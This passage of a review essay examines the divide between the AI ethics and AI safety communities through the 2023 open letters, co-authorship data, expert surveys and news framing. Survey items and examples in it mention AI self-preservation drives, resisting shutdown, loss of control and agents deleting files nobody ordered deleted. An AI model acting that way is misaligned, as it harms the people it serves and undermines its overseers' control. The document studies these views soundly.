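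They also objected to the institute itself. The reply, as quoted in Axbom (2023), calls it a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

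The two groups agreed on more policy than their tone suggests. They disagreed mainly about who was responsible. The institute described laboratories caught in a race to build minds that no one could reliably control, while the four critics described companies choosing to deploy harmful products. If the critics were right, talk of uncontrollable machines would give those companies an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor took a position between the two groups. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were all real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

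A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it.

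The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once. Otherwise, it said, the risk was less urgent than a continuing pandemic, a war that had made nuclear weapons an imminent threat, and climate change. The argument works well against executives who went on building, but less well against academics such as Hinton, who could think the danger was some years away and still want people to start working on it now.

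In June, Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete for it, which attracts investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought this image allowed a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the conversation. Their worry about regulation does not fit the pause letter well, since its signatories had asked for a moratorium and new regulators. It is a better fit for the extinction statement, which executives could sign without accepting any particular rule.

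The editors ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that such critics wanted to dismiss the question of existential risk or defer it to the distant future. By writing "actual risks", the editors did assume that existential risks are not real, which is the point in dispute.

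Some people on the safety side tried to ease the conflict. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time that August, that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published a joint letter proposing three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

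### What each side held against the other

The hostility between the two communities predated the letters. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience that he had until recently thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same subject. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Bender, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, objected to calling this a "schism" because the word implies that the two were once a single whole.

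*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) compiles the grievances of both sides. Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers assigned probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and did not explain how AI would cause one. They also saw the field as a narrow group, mostly white men from elite universities, who attracted money and attention that should have gone to people AI already harms. Researchers have since run experiments to test this last complaint, the distraction hypothesis.

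Some remarks by safety advocates made the complaint easy to believe. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in June 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the risks that Gebru had described, he replied that a takeover by digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

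Safety researchers complained in turn that ethics researchers dismissed catastrophic risk with insults, calling it pseudo-religious or a fetish, instead of arguing against it. They also objected to jokes about language models as "spicy autocorrect", because they thought the people making them had not seriously considered that the same models could become the basis of autonomous agents.

This grievance is the most relevant to agentic risk, and it has held up well because developers have since built such agents. The ethics researchers' demand for a convincing account of how AI would cause human extinction is harder to judge, because an agent that deletes files or breaks into a network is still far from being able to do that.

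Bristow and colleagues traced much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. In their account, safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. That would explain why the two sides disagree about urgency and funding, and why they doubt each other's good faith. Someone who finds the danger absurd will look for another reason why others keep talking about it. But Bristow and colleagues relied heavily on public statements, which come from the most outspoken members of each community, so surveys of individual experts provide a better test.

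### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the split in publication records. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security. They searched the titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". In a trial on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the keywords matched most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

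They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything between a mixed one. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers. They scored each author the same way, combining all of the author's papers.

To study collaboration, they drew a network in which each point is an author and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. Their main measure was homophily, the share of lines that join two people on the same side:

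H = (S + E) / (S + E + X),

where S is the number of links between two safety researchers, E the number between two ethics researchers, and X the number that cross from one side to the other. The result was 83.1%. If the two sides were the same size and people chose collaborators at random, it would be about 50%. Taken separately, 73.5% of the links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2% of those that involve an ethics researcher stay within ethics. Both percentages are lower than the overall one because each crossing link counts against both sides, but only once in the total.

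So researchers in each field mostly write with others in the same field. But the 83.1% figure is a poor measure of how separate the two fields are, for two reasons that come from how the labels work.

In Roytburg and Miller's data, the 17% of links that cross between safety and ethics must involve people who have published on both subjects and whom the calculation placed on one side or the other. They describe the links as joining authors "exclusively focused" on one subject, but that can't be true of these links, because any keyword in a co-written paper counts for both authors. Someone with only safety keywords therefore can't have a co-author with only ethics keywords. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% had only safety keywords, 22% had only ethics keywords, and 51% had both.

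The labeling method also creates some of the separation, because the labels come from the same papers as the co-authorship links. Suppose two people write three papers on reward hacking together. Both are labeled safety researchers because of those papers, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety researchers work with each other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, and the real network was more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers, so the check can't show how much of the division comes from that connection. A stricter test would take each pair of collaborators and label each person using only the papers written without the other.

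Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that safety and ethics researchers are connected mostly through a small share of authors. Two researchers who have never worked together may still be connected through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many passed through the authors with the most collaborators. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains and the top 5% on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) They then removed the best-connected authors and measured again. For comparison, they did the same on networks with shuffled labels and on networks with randomly rearranged links, where each author kept the same number of links.

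| Best-connected authors removed | Links within one side | Chains through top 5% of authors | The same, labels shuffled | The same, links rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. Their comparison networks indicate that nearly all of this concentration exists because a few people in the network have very many co-authors. When the labels are shuffled at random, which removes the divide between the fields, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. The real network also doesn't fall apart unusually fast. Removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 when the labels are shuffled and 59 when the links are rearranged.

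The rise in homophily is better evidence for their view. Removing the 200 best-connected authors lowers the share of links that cross between the fields from 17% to about 10%. Senior researchers with many collaborators seem to account for a disproportionate share of the links between fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs within five steps of each other. It was 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. It was 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. Safety researchers seem to form a fairly dense community, and ethics researchers a loose one.

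Even a perfect measure of co-authorship would show only who works together, not whether ethics researchers hold deflationary views or safety researchers fear autonomous AI. Researchers may share a grant but disagree about whether language models understand anything, or agree without ever having met. Margaret Mitchell, for example, co-wrote the parrot paper and later argued against building fully autonomous agents, but a list of her co-authors would reveal neither opinion.

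### What counts as a safety paper

The size and character of each community also depend on the definitions. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. They defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put research that makes ordinary models more robust or easier to explain in a separate reliability class.

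Silva and Oduro then looked up 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, 81% kept that label, but only 27% of the 1,882 safety papers kept theirs. Silva and Oduro put 31% of the safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and about 10% under ethics. One reason so many safety papers were relabelled is that the original safety keywords included "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which could appear in the abstract of almost any careful paper in the field. Much of the safety community in the co-authorship network may therefore consist of engineers who make models more dependable and have no particular opinion about machines escaping human control.

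Neither definition is simply correct. The broad one follows an older research agenda that treats robustness as part of safety. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow one because leading AI companies use something like it to decide which risks require action. Under this definition, their rules assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics, so they admit that their finding that research on race belongs to ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore also used measures that don't depend on the labels, such as the words an abstract uses to describe a harm.

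By those measures, the two fields differ in what they write about. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in the language of safety. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro read these numbers as evidence that the safety field's idea of humanity leaves some people out. A more limited reading is that safety researchers write about what a model does, such as producing a harmful output, and rarely about who is harmed.

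Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers at 6.0%. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of a rapidly growing total over the same period, which suggests that safety research has not displaced ethics research, although ethics might have grown faster if safety had not grown.

Few of the safety papers are about AI taking over or causing a catastrophe. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's defenses, and alignment training account for 72% of them. Research on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk makes up only 28 papers, or 1.3%. The true share is probably higher, because Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work.

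### Common problems, separate papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) avoided the gap left by missing preprints. They compared all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 with 1,780 safety papers gathered from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

Researchers have found that AI ethics and AI safety share many problems, including how to explain models' outputs, fix misleading benchmarks, prevent malicious use, document training data and teach systems human values. The two fields often approach the same problem with different aims. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use, while a safety researcher wants one that helps an engineer monitor the model. In work on AI agents, ethics researchers tend to study what goes wrong when people interact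 with them, and safety researchers what goes wrong when agents act alone or with other agents. Both kinds of work apply when an agent deletes the wrong folder because its user trusted it too much.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh next asked whether papers in one field discuss the other. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how much it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored low on both fell into a category called disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined some ideas without engaging much with the other field's positions, 59 did both, and 32 confronted the other field without looking for common ground.

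The 95.4% figure makes the split look worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper on the inner workings of a neural network will score low just by keeping to its subject. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field somewhere. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement was moderate at best (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments, so the higher figures do not come from an independent check.

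Their count of confrontations nonetheless comes closer than any co-authorship figure to measuring how often ethics researchers use deflationary skepticism against the fear of autonomous AI. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to confront safety as safety papers were to confront ethics, but only 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%) did so. In one example, ethics researchers made the deflationary argument that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. In another, they argued that talk of future threats obscures present harms, which is a complaint about priorities and requires no opinion on what the systems can do. An argument that was prominent in the letters of 2023 is therefore rare in the ethics literature, at least as an explicit theme, though researchers may believe it without writing a paper about it.

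Only six of the 163 papers discussed whether systems that are safe individually can be dangerous together, through collusion, failures of coordination, or simultaneous failures caused by shared components. The imaginary company with a thousand agents has this problem, and it needs safety researchers to predict the failure and ethics researchers to identify who will suffer from it.

### More than two camps

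Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps is false and that repeating it does damage. Someone can agree with safety researchers on one question and ethics researchers on another. The questions they list include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, whether the concentration of power in those companies is undemocratic, and whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. Many participants belong to neither camp, including regulators, security professionals, open-source developers, investors who want faster progress, and people in poorer countries. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

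The publication data support part of this. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, and changing the definitions alone could reclassify most of the safety papers. But the data also suggest that the division affects whom researchers work with, even if it is too crude to describe what they think. Bristow and colleagues themselves still refer to the two groups when they explain where the groups "actually" differ.

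Bristow and colleagues mainly fear sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions come to follow from the group they belong to. Political scientists regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. It also leaves fewer of what they call "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. A critic of AI hype who warns about agents would be one, as would a safety researcher who objects to a colleague's dismissal of bias. Bristow and colleagues recommend that researchers deliberately take on this role, and that rivals work together to test the factual claims they dispute.

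Some ethics researchers do not want a reconciliation until safety researchers acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies whether or not the risk is real. That seems a modest request, since safety researchers could agree without thinking the risk any smaller.

Bristow and colleagues also object to calling one set of problems "near term" and the other "long term", because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control could cause significant harm within a decade, "if not already". AI agents have made the labels even harder to apply. When software acting for a hospital or a bank does something nobody ordered, an ethics researcher can study it as a present harm and a safety researcher as a failure of control.

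## What experts on each side believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believe. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts his below 1%.

### Nine statements about AI

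Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended.

Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews that another researcher had conducted with AI experts, then rewrote the nine main objections as survey statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

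| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
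| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

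Many respondents must have held both skeptical and worried beliefs. If 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% think both, because the two shares add up to 120%. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% think researchers should be concerned and that future AIs will be mere tools, and at least 12% think researchers should be concerned and that we can always turn AIs off.

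The overlap is larger for doubts about the technology. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, while 73% disagreed or were neutral. So at least half of the respondents were unconvinced that existing methods can produce AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These overlaps are minimums and assume that the same people answered each question.

These combinations of views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. One respondent doubted that neural networks could produce AGI but thought people could certainly use AI tools where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" than about evil AI.

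### "Tool" and "agent"

Field nevertheless concluded from correlations between experts' answers that they fall into two worldviews. Those who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field called this outlook "AI as controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the expectation that AIs will have self-preservation drives with concern about catastrophe.

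These correlations show which beliefs tend to go together, but many people could still hold some beliefs from each list. Field counted any correlation of 0.25 or more as a link, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²).

The tool view also differs from the parrot view. Field asked about future AIs, not whether language models understand anything. Respondents with the tool view tended to want AGI built sooner, which would be surprising if they thought the whole field was hype. They seem to have expected powerful machines that follow instructions.

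The averages suggest that safety researchers differ from the others more over whether we can control machines than over what drives machines will develop. They scored only slightly higher than academics on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but more than 1.6 points lower on whether we can always turn AIs off. An engineer may therefore expect such drives but not worry about them, believing that the machine can always be turned off.

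### Does ignorance cause skepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's argument that agents will pursue survival whatever their goals. Some 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

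People who knew the terms worried more. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

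The causation could just as well run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers are the clearest case, because they presumably chose their field because they took the risk seriously, and then learned its vocabulary on the job. They made up about a tenth of the sample, and the nine averages in the table appear to come from just seven of them, since each average is a whole number divided by seven.

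Those seven can't explain the whole gap. Their average was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 20% and 25%, still well below 41%. But that figure would come from fewer than 20 people, some of whom may also have read about safety because they were worried.

Two other results count against the ignorance theory. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the term for this, so people who don't know the vocabulary may still know the argument. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. But a few minutes' reading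 is a weak treatment, and only 87 people got past that stage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast to learn how people get from a belief about the technology to a conclusion about danger, which agreement scores don't show. Many prominent AI researchers and executives have explained their views at length on the podcast.

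They treated each opinion as a conclusion resting on premises of five types:

- factual, about what is or was the case
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what leads to what
- definitional, about what a term covers
- evaluative, about what is good or bad

Two language models separately extracted each speaker's premises, including unstated ones the argument needed, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they located the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after any other clash was settled.

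LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews and were not answering each other. In the extracted version of his argument, LeCun expects gradual progress, with engineers building a system about as smart as a cat before anything smarter and adding guardrails as they go. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades without starting from a general theory of safety. He thinks the urge to dominate belongs to social species, and that people have little reason to build it into machines. If some systems go rogue, he thinks people can use good ones against them. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

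Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to remain free of bugs for a century or more while it modified itself and dealt with malicious people. Mathematical checking can approach certainty about such a system but never reach it. People can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from an existential one.

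Truong and colleagues found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of them fundamental. These are whether AI will develop gradually enough for guardrails to keep up, whether good systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies when the first failure may be the last. The other four, including whether jet engines or perpetual motion is the better comparison, follow from the disagreement about gradual development. All seven concern how the technology will behave and whether people could recover from its failures, not values, since both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

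Some of the opposing views in this dispute are compatible. A system could improve gradually and still modify itself, so the first root isn't a strict contradiction. Someone could also agree with LeCun that the risk is manageable and with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee safety forever. That person would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values and isn't among the seven clashes.

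LeCun's optimism also offers limited reassurance about today's agents. He expects explicit guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans, to work in a different kind of AI built around objectives. He says language models, which run most of today's agents, can't be controlled this way. Someone who accepted his whole argument and didn't fear superintelligence could therefore still worry about giving an agent the company's passwords.

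A study of 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk attributed the disagreement, on average, 40% to causal beliefs, 26% to forecasts, 19% to facts, 11% to values and 4% to definitions. In disputes about AI and human relationships, the share for values was 30%, so the method can detect disagreements about values. But an earlier study by two of the researchers found that language models tend to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too often. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the sorting of conflicts into types.

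Some of the podcast's guests were both skeptical and worried. The AI researcher Sergey Levine said that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems that are too capable. The models classified his view as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. Eight speakers argued that the danger is human misuse, not autonomous AI. That distinction fits badly when a person gives an agent access and the agent does damage nobody ordered.

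### Surveys since Field's

Field's survey predates most use of AI agents. Later surveys, some of them larger, don't record the same people's views on both whether language models understand anything and whether agents are dangerous.

The largest survey comes from University College London, which asked researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 10.6% of the 3,718 answers mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 5.1% hype, 4.0% alignment and control, and 3.4% existential risk. One respondent dismissed the idea of superintelligent AI going rogue but worried about people deploying "way more 'stupid' AI" to benefit themselves at others' expense.

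Karanam took the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the headlines. It does count against the idea that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but the question asked only for people's greatest worry. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A researcher could put the chance at 5% and still name misinformation as their greatest worry.

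Neither kind of survey closely measures the actual danger. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis". Another researcher, who had ignored an invitation to take part, suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. That concern applies equally to Field's survey, which had a 10% response rate.

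For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) sought more considered answers. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them each other's reasons and letting them revise their ratings. Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and false information 12.8%. Their estimate for misaligned AI was about 17%, falling to 9% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

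These numbers are high partly because a loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. The panelists also work on AI risk, and they gave probabilities only for the risks they knew best. When all of them could choose three top concerns from the whole list, the leading answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), a mixture that doesn't belong to AI safety or AI ethics alone.

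For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees generally expected AI to go from being an assistant or tool to developing further AI autonomously. They saw "tool" and "agent" as successive stages of the same technology, so a person could consider this year's systems tools and still expect a later one to be an agent.

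Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Field and colleagues found many interviewees through papers on self-improving AI and through personal contacts, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

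Even a survey from 2026 can be out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that recent cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of leading models "all happened after the survey closed" and would surely have affected the results.

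## How news and social media describe AI

Unlike experts answering survey questions, journalists and social media users choose their own subjects and words, so their articles and posts can show how people describe AI unprompted. Researchers have sorted huge numbers of these texts, but seldom into categories that match deflationary skepticism and autonomy fear.

### From texts to frames

Content analysis is a method of turning texts into counts. Researchers define a set of categories, and at least two people separately apply them to the same sample. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

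α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

with 0 again meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. When a collection is too large to read, researchers have a language model label the rest, after checking its labels against the human ones. Precision is the share of texts the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of texts belonging there that the model found. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two.

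A topic model needs no categories in advance. An algorithm groups words that tend to occur together, and a researcher reads each group and names it. Older topic models ignore the order of words, so they treat "people control AI" and "AI controls people" as nearly the same. Newer ones begin by giving each word a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. In a method called "discourse atoms", an algorithm then finds perhaps one or two hundred further vectors, the atoms, and approximates each word as a weighted sum of a few of them:

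v(word) ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …

The words closest to an atom indicate its topic.

A frame, unlike a topic, is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features and suggests who is responsible and what should be done. An article that ridicules the idea of AI taking over uses much the same words as one that warns of it. Telling them apart requires reading them to see what each author presents as the problem, whom they blame and what remedy they want.

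### Tool or coworker

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined topic models with interviews in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" or "robot". They kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, on average 84 of an article's 789 words. They also collected 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts, ending in April 2023, shortly before Twitter (now X) shut down the access they had used.

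One of the Twitter topics was labeled "Existential Risk", and its nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". A newspaper topic about campaigns against such risks included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", but also "originally appeared", presumably from notices on reprinted articles. Newspapers gave relatively more space to devices and components, while Twitter users gave relatively more to social issues. None of the topics in the published selection is about hype, parrots or text prediction. The Twitter collection ends less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so it would have missed most of the argument about them.

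Interviews give a better idea of how people use frames. Anthis and colleagues spoke to 44 AI professionals recruited through online events on LinkedIn. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part in both years. They identified three debates: whether people should build AI from explicit rules or let it learn from data, whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

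Sergio, a software engineer (all the names are pseudonyms), said in 2023 that talk of AI coworkers was "more a marketing ploy" and that he still saw AI as a tool. He also said he would "switch off completely" when he heard words like "catastrophic". Another interviewee, Raymond, called a chatbot "an early proto-entity", but in 2021 he worried that a malicious person could do enormous damage with a tool that never refuses an order. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, didn't expect even superintelligent AI to resemble a person. He compared such systems to a "cacophony" of millions of personalities, probably with no overarching goal.

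Automation researchers often measure how much the user does separately from how much the machine does. Anthis and colleagues found that their interviewees mostly combined the two into a single scale from tool to coworker. An AI agent that works unsupervised for hours but has nothing like a human mind has no obvious place on that scale. Someone who denies that such an agent has a mind may therefore seem to deny that it can act on its own.

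Anthis and colleagues quote no interviewee who uses the phrase "stochastic parrot". They introduce it to interpret Diana, a data scientist who complained that people no longer care about cause and effect and "just want to predict, predict, predict". Her complaint began with statistical models that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it isn't only about language models. Anthis and colleagues also treat the parrot metaphor as a way of presenting language models as designed from the top down, like older technologies. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which objects to what models absorb from huge collections of text. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about the slogan. But Diana also said of an AI system she had tried, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time," which shows that one person can dislike the method and still be awed by the result.

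The interviewees had trouble saying who is responsible when AI does harm. Simon, a salesperson, said in 2021 that developers build "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody is fully accountable. By 2023 he was saying that a computer is only as biased as its data. Blaming the data was the most common answer, though Manish, a manager, told fellow developers that they couldn't hide behind it. Paul, a professor, described an AI ethics committee at a large international organization that broke up without agreeing on any standard. He thought that an AI that does as it is told can't be evil, and that the blame belongs to "the person who gave the order". But he said other members were frustrated that they couldn't make AI a moral agent.

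These answers complicate Bender and Inie's advice to assign agency to the people who build and use a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, supports that advice, warning that descriptions of AI as an agent may conceal the people and institutions behind it. But calling AI a tool doesn't necessarily identify those people, since a speaker can just as easily blame a dataset. If an agent deletes a company's records, calling the agent only a tool doesn't settle whether the developer, the employer or the employee is responsible.

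Anthis and colleagues also suspect that messages lose their caveats as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which attracts investors. They point out that Sam Altman said Yudkowsky, who has long wanted to slow AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot image might likewise "dampen the demand for regulation". Both ideas are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of how audiences respond.

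### Which risks the news reports

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms that English-language news outlets in six countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 178,172 links to articles but could retrieve only 31,252 texts, because the others were missing or behind paywalls and registration pages. The language model GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and summarized 36,793 effects. It then sorted the summaries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications. On 300 summaries that the researchers labeled by hand, its average F1 score was 0.90.

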